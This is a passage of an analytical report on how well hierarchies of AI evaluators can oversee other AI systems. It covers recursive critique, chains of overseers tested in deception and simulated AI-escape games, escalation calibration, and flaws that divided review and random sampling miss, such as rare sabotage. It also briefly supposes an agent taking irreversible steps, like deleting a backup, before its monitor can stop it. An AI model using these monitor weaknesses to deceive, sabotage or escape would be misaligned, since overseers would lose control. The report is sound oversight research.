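4. Staff encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT‑6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

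The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. If 10,000 agents did all the work, each sent about 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens, or about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 agents, so if each message went to one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged a message. The agents evidently did most of their work without talking to each other. They also had far more computing than the groups in the study by Kim and colleagues, which shared about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

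According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that.

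The Lean proof removed the need for a hierarchy of reviewers to judge the result. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, and Scientific American says it "all but guarantees" correctness. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) points out that such proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently.

A reliable check makes a large group much more useful. Suppose 10,000 agents work separately and each has one chance in 2,000 of finding a correct proof. On average, five will succeed, and the chance that none does is under 1%. If all the others submit wrong proofs and a reviewer mistakenly accepts 1% of them, the accepted proofs will include about 100 wrong ones and the five correct ones. Adding agents increases both numbers in proportion, so an accepted proof is no more likely to be right. If a checker accepts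 only correct proofs, the group needs just one success, because the checker rejects all the wrong ones.

A computer can verify that a proof follows from its assumptions, but most work that an evaluator tree would judge cannot be checked this way. For example, there is no equivalent check that a 500,000-line log contains no misconduct. Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the original question.

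The case shows that 10,000 agents can work together productively, but not that the problem needed so many. OpenAI gives no result for a smaller group on the same problem, and its staff changed the prompts, the number of agents and the model during the search. OpenAI also does not mention any hierarchy within the groups.

Credit for the result is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

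### Critiques of critiques

Where no computer can check the answer, evaluators might check each other. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. At the first level, a person compares two answers to a question and gives their own. At the second level, another person also reads two first-level critiques. The third level adds two second-level critiques to the reading.

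Higher levels use more work, so the researchers compared them with votes that took about the same effort. A third-level critique takes about as much effort as seven separate answers, counting everything it builds on. Thirty-two people took part, and each task had 64 multiple-choice questions:

| Method | English reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among seven answers | 57.0% | 85.9% |
| Vote among five first-level critiques | 63.3% | 88.3% |
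| Vote among three second-level critiques | 63.0% | 91.1% |
| One third-level critique | 67.2% | 93.8% |

Extra levels therefore helped at equal effort when people judged other people's work, but the third level beat a vote on the second by only two or three questions per task. In all five tasks that the researchers tried with two levels, second-level critiques scored zero to four percentage points higher than votes among first-level ones.

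The results were less consistent when people judged critiques written by AI models. Adding the third level lowered people's accuracy in three of four tests. With the larger of two models, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 65.6% in mathematics but rose from 64.1% to 71.9% in English. These tests had no equal-effort votes for comparison.

When AI models did all the judging, critiques at any level mostly failed to improve on the first answers. The results for one model, Qwen2.5 14B, show why. It was right at least 97% of the time when both of the answers or critiques it compared were right, less than 2% of the time when both were wrong, and little better than chance when they disagreed. Extra levels therefore passed on whatever the lower levels agreed about, including their shared mistakes. Qwen2.5 14B is far weaker than current models, which may be better at spotting a mistake that two others have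 made.

A reviewer on the third level reads both original answers and all four earlier critiques. This preserves the detail lost in an evaluator tree, where superiors read only reports, but reviewers have more to read at each level.

In 2026, Sander and colleagues observed a similar problem with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. In their group of five agents, a tester checked the solution and an approver then reviewed the result. About 65% of attempts failed, but the approver sent work back in only 19 of the 257 attempts examined. Some failures were timeouts that an approver could not have prevented. The researchers suggest that once the tester has accepted the solver's understanding of the task, the approver has little reason to question it. They recommend telling reviewers to look actively for faults.

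### Chains of overseers

Another way to stack evaluators is nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. This forms a chain in which every step has to succeed, rather than a tree that combines reports.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured single steps of such a chain with four games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. The games were the party game Mafia, debates before a judge, a search for harmful functions hidden in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games out of 11. They then calculated the chance that a longer chain would succeed by multiplying the chances of success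 at each step.

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation can favour a moderate number of steps. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with capability. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable. If n equal steps cover the distance, each overseer faces a model that is 800/n points more capable, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

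[1 / (1 + 10^(2/n − 1))]^n.

| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Adding steps makes each step easier but also adds chances to fail. If the game gives the overseer no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step is best.

Engels and colleagues applied their method to the four games, choosing the best number of steps from one to 20. For a final model 400 points more capable than the first overseer, they estimated success rates of 9.4% for the simulated escape, 10.0% for hidden code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The debate result is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

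These estimates assume that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. The researchers acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors accumulate or partly cancel out. The calculation also does not hold computing power constant, so it cannot show whether a longer chain would be better than giving more computing power to a single overseer.

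Because the opponents had instructions to win, the failure rates combine the overseers' honest mistakes with the effects of deliberate deception. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, everyone was supposed to find the right answer, so the mistakes were probably mostly honest. But those experiments had at most three levels, and Engels and colleagues ran only one step at a time. Neither study can therefore show how often a six-level tree would fail if all its evaluators were honest, or how much worse it would do if some were not.

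## Which limits bind on a deep tree of AI evaluators

Without measurements of a six-level evaluator tree, the best guide to its limits is the theory of human hierarchies. That theory depends on a few human quantities, such as wages and reading time, and each has a rough counterpart for AI:

| Quantity in a human hierarchy | Counterpart in an evaluator tree |
|---|---|
| Time to read one report | Time for one call to a model, which can take in many reports at once |
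| Wage | Price of computing |
| How well information keeps | How long a verdict still applies to the system under review |
| Attention | Amount of text a model can read accurately |
| Cost of learning | Cost of training, which the developer pays once for all copies |
| Expert's time per question | Price of asking a stronger model, or minutes of a person's time |

### Waiting time and computing prices

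A finished log does not change while evaluators read it, so a deeper tree takes longer to reach a verdict but is no less accurate. The wait is also short. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) timed AI judges that returned only a verdict and its probability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.89 seconds. If all the evaluators on a level worked at once at that speed, the base and six levels above it would take about 13 seconds. The actual wait would be longer, because each level has to wait for its slowest evaluator and written reports take longer than bare verdicts. But even at a minute per level, the tree would reach its verdict in seven minutes.

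A seven-minute delay matters if the system under review is still running. An AI agent that takes a step every ten seconds would take 42 more steps before the root evaluator could stop it, and some of them, such as deleting a backup, might be irreversible. Van Zandt's remedy for delay was to let lower offices decide on fresher information. Here, that would mean letting base evaluators pause the agent themselves while the root looks for wider patterns. If the developer retrains the system in the meantime, the verdict may also describe a version that is no longer used.

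Faster evaluators can greatly raise the limit on hierarchy size. In Van Zandt's model, halving the time that every task takes, at the same cost per task, replaces b with its square root, which squares the upper bound on size. In the earlier example, where b is 0.5 and W is 0.01, the bound rises from 768 units to about 590,000. But if the system under review also starts acting twice as fast, b returns to 0.5 and the gain disappears. Both are likely to speed up together when the evaluators and the system run on similar models, since the same improvements apply to both.

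Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the wage in Van Zandt's model fell that much and b stayed at 0.5, the bound would rise about 40-fold in a year, from 768 units to about 31,000. The rate varies by task, from 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, so the bound might rise between 17-fold and 70-fold. Van Zandt's organisations divide a budget, so the model is only an analogy for an evaluator tree.

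These estimates are for a fixed level of performance, but evaluators may have to keep up with the newest systems. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, twice as much as the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 31 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini.

Even so, price is unlikely to limit depth. At GPT-6 Astra's price, a tree with a million base evaluators and a span of 10 would cost about $13,500, of which the root would account for just over one cent. Real pieces of a log are longer than the items in this test, but even if that made every call 100 times as expensive, the root would cost only about $1.20, so removing the root would save almost nothing. With a span of 10, about 90% of the cost is for the base evaluators, however many levels are above them.

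### Choosing span and depth together

Wide spans reduce the number of reports in which a flaw can disappear, but they may take longer to read. Suppose that each level keeps 99% of the flaws that reach it, and that a tree has to cover about a million pieces. The last three columns show the delay when an evaluator can take in 1, 10 or 100 reports per unit of time:

| Span | Levels | Flaws kept | Delay at 1 report per unit | Delay at 10 | Delay at 100 |
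|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 82% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 90% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 94% | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 | 97% | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 98% | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |

If evaluators read one report at a time, a span of 4 is better than a span of 2 because it is just as fast and keeps more flaws. The choice between 4 and 10 depends on whether 20 units of waiting matter more than 4% of the flaws, and for a finished log they probably don't.

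If an evaluator can take in 10 reports at once, a span of 10 is both faster and more accurate than any narrower span, and the same holds for 100. Speed and accuracy conflict only when the span exceeds the evaluator's capacity, so greater capacity favours wider, shallower trees.

The table assumes that an evaluator with 100 reports is as careful as one with two. With n pieces and a span of s, there are ln n / ln s levels, so when losses are small, the total loss is roughly that number times the loss per level. Widening the span reduces the total loss as long as the loss per level grows proportionally more slowly than ln s. Going from a span of 10 to 100 halves the number of levels, so if evaluators lose 1% per level at a span of 10, the wider span is better unless they lose more than about 2% at 100.

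Longer inputs can make a model less accurate. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) warns that having a model check a whole set of claims at once becomes unreliable as the set grows. In *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026), a model reached the right decision about an incorrect cross-reference in 18 of 20 trials when given small regions of building documents, compared with 9 of 20 when given whole pages. But on a task that required comparing several documents, it was right in only 1 of 20 trials with small regions, compared with 7 of 20 with whole pages. This suggests giving base evaluators small pieces and using wide spans above them, although each comparison comes from a single task.

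### Copies of a model add no expertise

In Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, depth can be limited because experts have to learn everything the people below them know. Copying a trained model reproduces this shared knowledge with almost no further training, but a layer of identical copies has no knowledge that the layer below it lacks.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

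k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member did better than the panel.

Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, and the correlation might be lower for clear-cut flaws. Copies of a single model would presumably share even more errors than these nine did. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, reports that three different monitors outperformed three copies of one monitor by a factor of 2.4 with the same amount of computing.

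A higher level therefore needs a stronger model, better tools or a human being. Li and colleagues tested a stronger model. Each case went first to JEV, a commercial model that returns verdicts without explanations and costs 277 times less per judgment than GPT-6 Astra. If JEV's confidence was too low, it passed the case to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV passed 31% to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets, JEV had to pass on 74% of cases for the combination to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy.

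JEV did about as well as GPT-6 Astra when it could read the verdict directly from the text, such as when checking whether a source supports an answer. It did worse when it had to reason its way to the verdict, as on logic puzzles, where it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Cheap base evaluators might therefore be enough to spot a forbidden command in a log, but not to work out whether a complicated change to the software is safe.

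Better tools can also help. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge searches the web for evidence, and if it remains unsure, it gives no verdict and flags the case for a person. The method sets its thresholds on examples with known answers so that the error rate among the verdicts it does give stays below a chosen level. This works only if the examples resemble the real cases. If one in 1,000 pieces of a log contains misconduct, 100 randomly chosen pieces have a 90% chance of containing none.

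### Knowing when to escalate

All these arrangements depend on evaluators recognising the cases they are likely to get wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a weaker model should hand over to a stronger one. Once it has finished a piece of work, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. If q is 95%, handing over costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 20, the threshold is 90%.

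The rule works only if a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A model that is 92% confident but right only 82% of the time would keep cases that it should pass on. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra loss from such errors and concludes that better-calibrated confidence helps more than a cleverer rule for passing cases on.

Experiments suggest that models often judge this badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked eight models to judge questions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act or refer the case to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. When the researchers supplied an accuracy figure for each case, the models still differed greatly in caution. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to refer at an accuracy of about 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B still referred most cases at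 accuracies near 100%.

If a wrong decision is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, a model should refer a case to a person when its chance of being right is below 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to do this calculation explicitly, and it then chose correctly whether to refer almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. But the prompt told the model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because the training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy.

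*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask about missing information while they work. Each of its 300 software and database tasks has three to five important facts removed or obscured, and agents can put questions to a simulated person. Given all the facts, the four models tested solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts, but when they had to ask, they solved 5–39%. On software tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

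The scoring partly explains the size of the drop, because an agent had to ask about every gap to succeed. An agent that noticed each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, would notice all four only 13% of the time. But even the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about only 61% of the gaps in database tasks and 35% in software tasks. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may ask more readily. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

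An evaluator's errors matter most when it is confident. JEV gave 2,332 of its verdicts a probability of 100%, and about 50 of them were wrong according to the official answers. GPT-6 Astra got almost exactly the same ones wrong, so passing them on to it would not have helped. Some of these official answers were probably mistaken, since a human check of a smaller sample found many faulty ones.

JEV was also more often confidently wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written. JEV and two OpenAI models did barely better than chance at spotting false statements in general answers when they had no source to check against, with an average confidence above 90%. Looking for misconduct in a log may resemble this task, because evaluators have no correct log to compare it with.

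### Hours of human review

People may still have to settle the hardest cases. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that AI judges differed most from people on measures of safety, and recommended using them for a first pass. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six models the research group tested in November 2026 met its standard for employees on real work tasks.

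In Garicano's example, the floor and two layers of experts left 0.32% of problems unsolved. If the same share of a million pieces reached human reviewers, they would have 3,200 cases. At 15 minutes each, these would take 800 hours, or two full weeks for ten people. If the developer retrained the system every week, the reviewers' verdicts would be out of date by the time they finished. A tree that delivers its reports in minutes can therefore still be slow if people must judge the remaining cases.

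The share of cases reaching people could easily be larger. If each layer of AI evaluators passed on 31% of its cases, as JEV did, three layers would leave people about 30,000 cases, or 7,400 hours of review. Getting the share below 0.32% would take five layers, each stronger than the last. If each layer passed on 74%, it would take 20 layers, and developers don't have 20 successively stronger models. The percentage passed on would probably also rise from layer to layer, because the remaining cases are harder.

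The hours of human review grow in proportion to the amount of work unless the AI evaluators pass a smaller share of it to humans. At the same rate, ten million pieces would need 8,000 human hours, and cheaper computing would not reduce that number. The human reviewer is Garicano's case of an expert whom the organisation cannot duplicate.

People can read a random sample instead, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests for large collections of logs. In the same 800 hours, they could read 3,200 random pieces. If one piece in 1,000 contained a certain kind of flaw, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one example. If only one piece in the whole log contained it, their chance would be 0.32%. Sampling is therefore good for finding common problems but not a rare act of sabotage.

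### Flaws between distant pieces

Some flaws, like the spare password and the switched-off login record, appear only when someone compares distant parts of the work. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find such flaws by putting 16 contradictions into four long documents. In a contract, for example, one section required all disputes to go to arbitration and another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Either one model read the whole document, or five copies each read a part and the system combined their reviews into one report.

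| Model | Found by one reader | Found by five readers of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0.0% |

In these runs, the instructions about who should read which sections did not match the documents' structure. Fukui corrected the instructions and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 on two documents. One reader found 87.5% of the contradictions and five readers found 15.0%, so the faulty instructions had not caused the drop.

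Fukui concludes that better models will not solve the problem. This holds for any information the reports omit, but instructions can change what they omit. Nobody told the five readers that others were reading the rest of the document, so they had no reason to mention a clause that looked sound on its own. The designers of an evaluator tree could tell its base evaluators to list every promise, permission and password they see. The experiment therefore shows how much a divided review misses by default, not the best a tree could do. However, longer lists would use up the attention of the evaluators above.

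Important combinations can be hard to find even when they are reported. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes automated checks on 220 runs of an AI system. The checks produced 10,453 findings. More than 10,000 were marginal problems within single runs, and only 23 were more serious findings from comparing runs. A superior who read the findings in random order would meet one of those 23 about once every 450 findings.

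Comparing every piece with every other piece would avoid relying on summaries, but a million pieces form about 500 billion pairs. Checking every pair would cost about $22 million at JEV's price and about $6 billion at GPT-6 Astra's. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a fixed budget can cover 13 times as many pieces each year when each is checked separately, but only 3.6 times as many when every pair needs a check.

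Checking pairs is not always enough either. If an agent is allowed to spend $100 and makes three payments of $40, any two are within the limit but all three together exceed it. Checking every group of three among a million pieces would cost about $7 trillion, even at JEV's price.

Faults in how agents interact are harder to detect when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a fault in how they interact with other companies' agents. The companies' trees have no common root, so the companies would have to share what they observe to detect such a fault.

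### When a deep tree is unnecessary

Some work needs no tree of evaluators because a computer can check the result, as Lean did for the Navier–Stokes proof. Software tests can similarly check some properties of a program. Evaluators then need to judge only the work that these checks don't cover.

Models that can read long inputs can also make most of the levels unnecessary. Suppose a model can read a million tokens accurately. A log of 500,000 lines with ten tokens per line would then need only five readers and a root. If each report took 1,000 tokens, one evaluator could read 1,000 of them, and two levels above the base would cover a million pieces. In Fukui's experiment, a single reader did far better than five, so a developer should divide an input only when it is too long for one model or one model would read it less accurately than several would.

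If the root can also search the original log, it needs the reports only to know where to look, so losing details on the way up matters less.

These are strong reasons to prefer shallow trees, but shallow trees still have limits. The best single reader in Fukui's main experiment missed a fifth of the contradictions, and a root that searches the log must first suspect a problem. A few levels can also be useful if their members differ. *The Horizon Gap* describes a medical system with tiers modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The lower tiers caught as many as 24% of individual agents' errors, and removing them reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried.

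### Ranking the limits

No single experiment compares all these limits, so ranking them requires judgement. Flaws between distant pieces come first because they caused large losses with only five readers, and because cheaper computing reduces them more slowly than it eases other limits. Confident mistakes come next because they limit a tree's accuracy at any size, since adding levels cannot correct a case that never moves up. Whether human time is a limit depends on the developer's choice, but if people must settle the hard cases, it is the limit most certain to tighten as the work grows. Wider spans and access to the original log can reduce the loss of details, and delay and price matter only in special cases.

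| Rank | Limit | Condition under which it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence between distant pieces | Flaws show only in combination, and nobody knows beforehand which pieces belong together |
| 2 | Missing expertise and confident mistakes | Base evaluators do not recognise hard cases, or nobody above them is better at judging those cases |
| 3 | Human time | People must settle the hardest cases, and the share reaching them does not fall as the work grows |
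| 4 | Details lost in reports | The tree has many levels, the flaws are subtle, and superiors cannot or do not check the original |
| 5 | Delay | The system is still acting, or its developer retrains it before the verdict arrives |
| 6 | Price of computing | Each piece matters little, or evaluators must compare all pairs |
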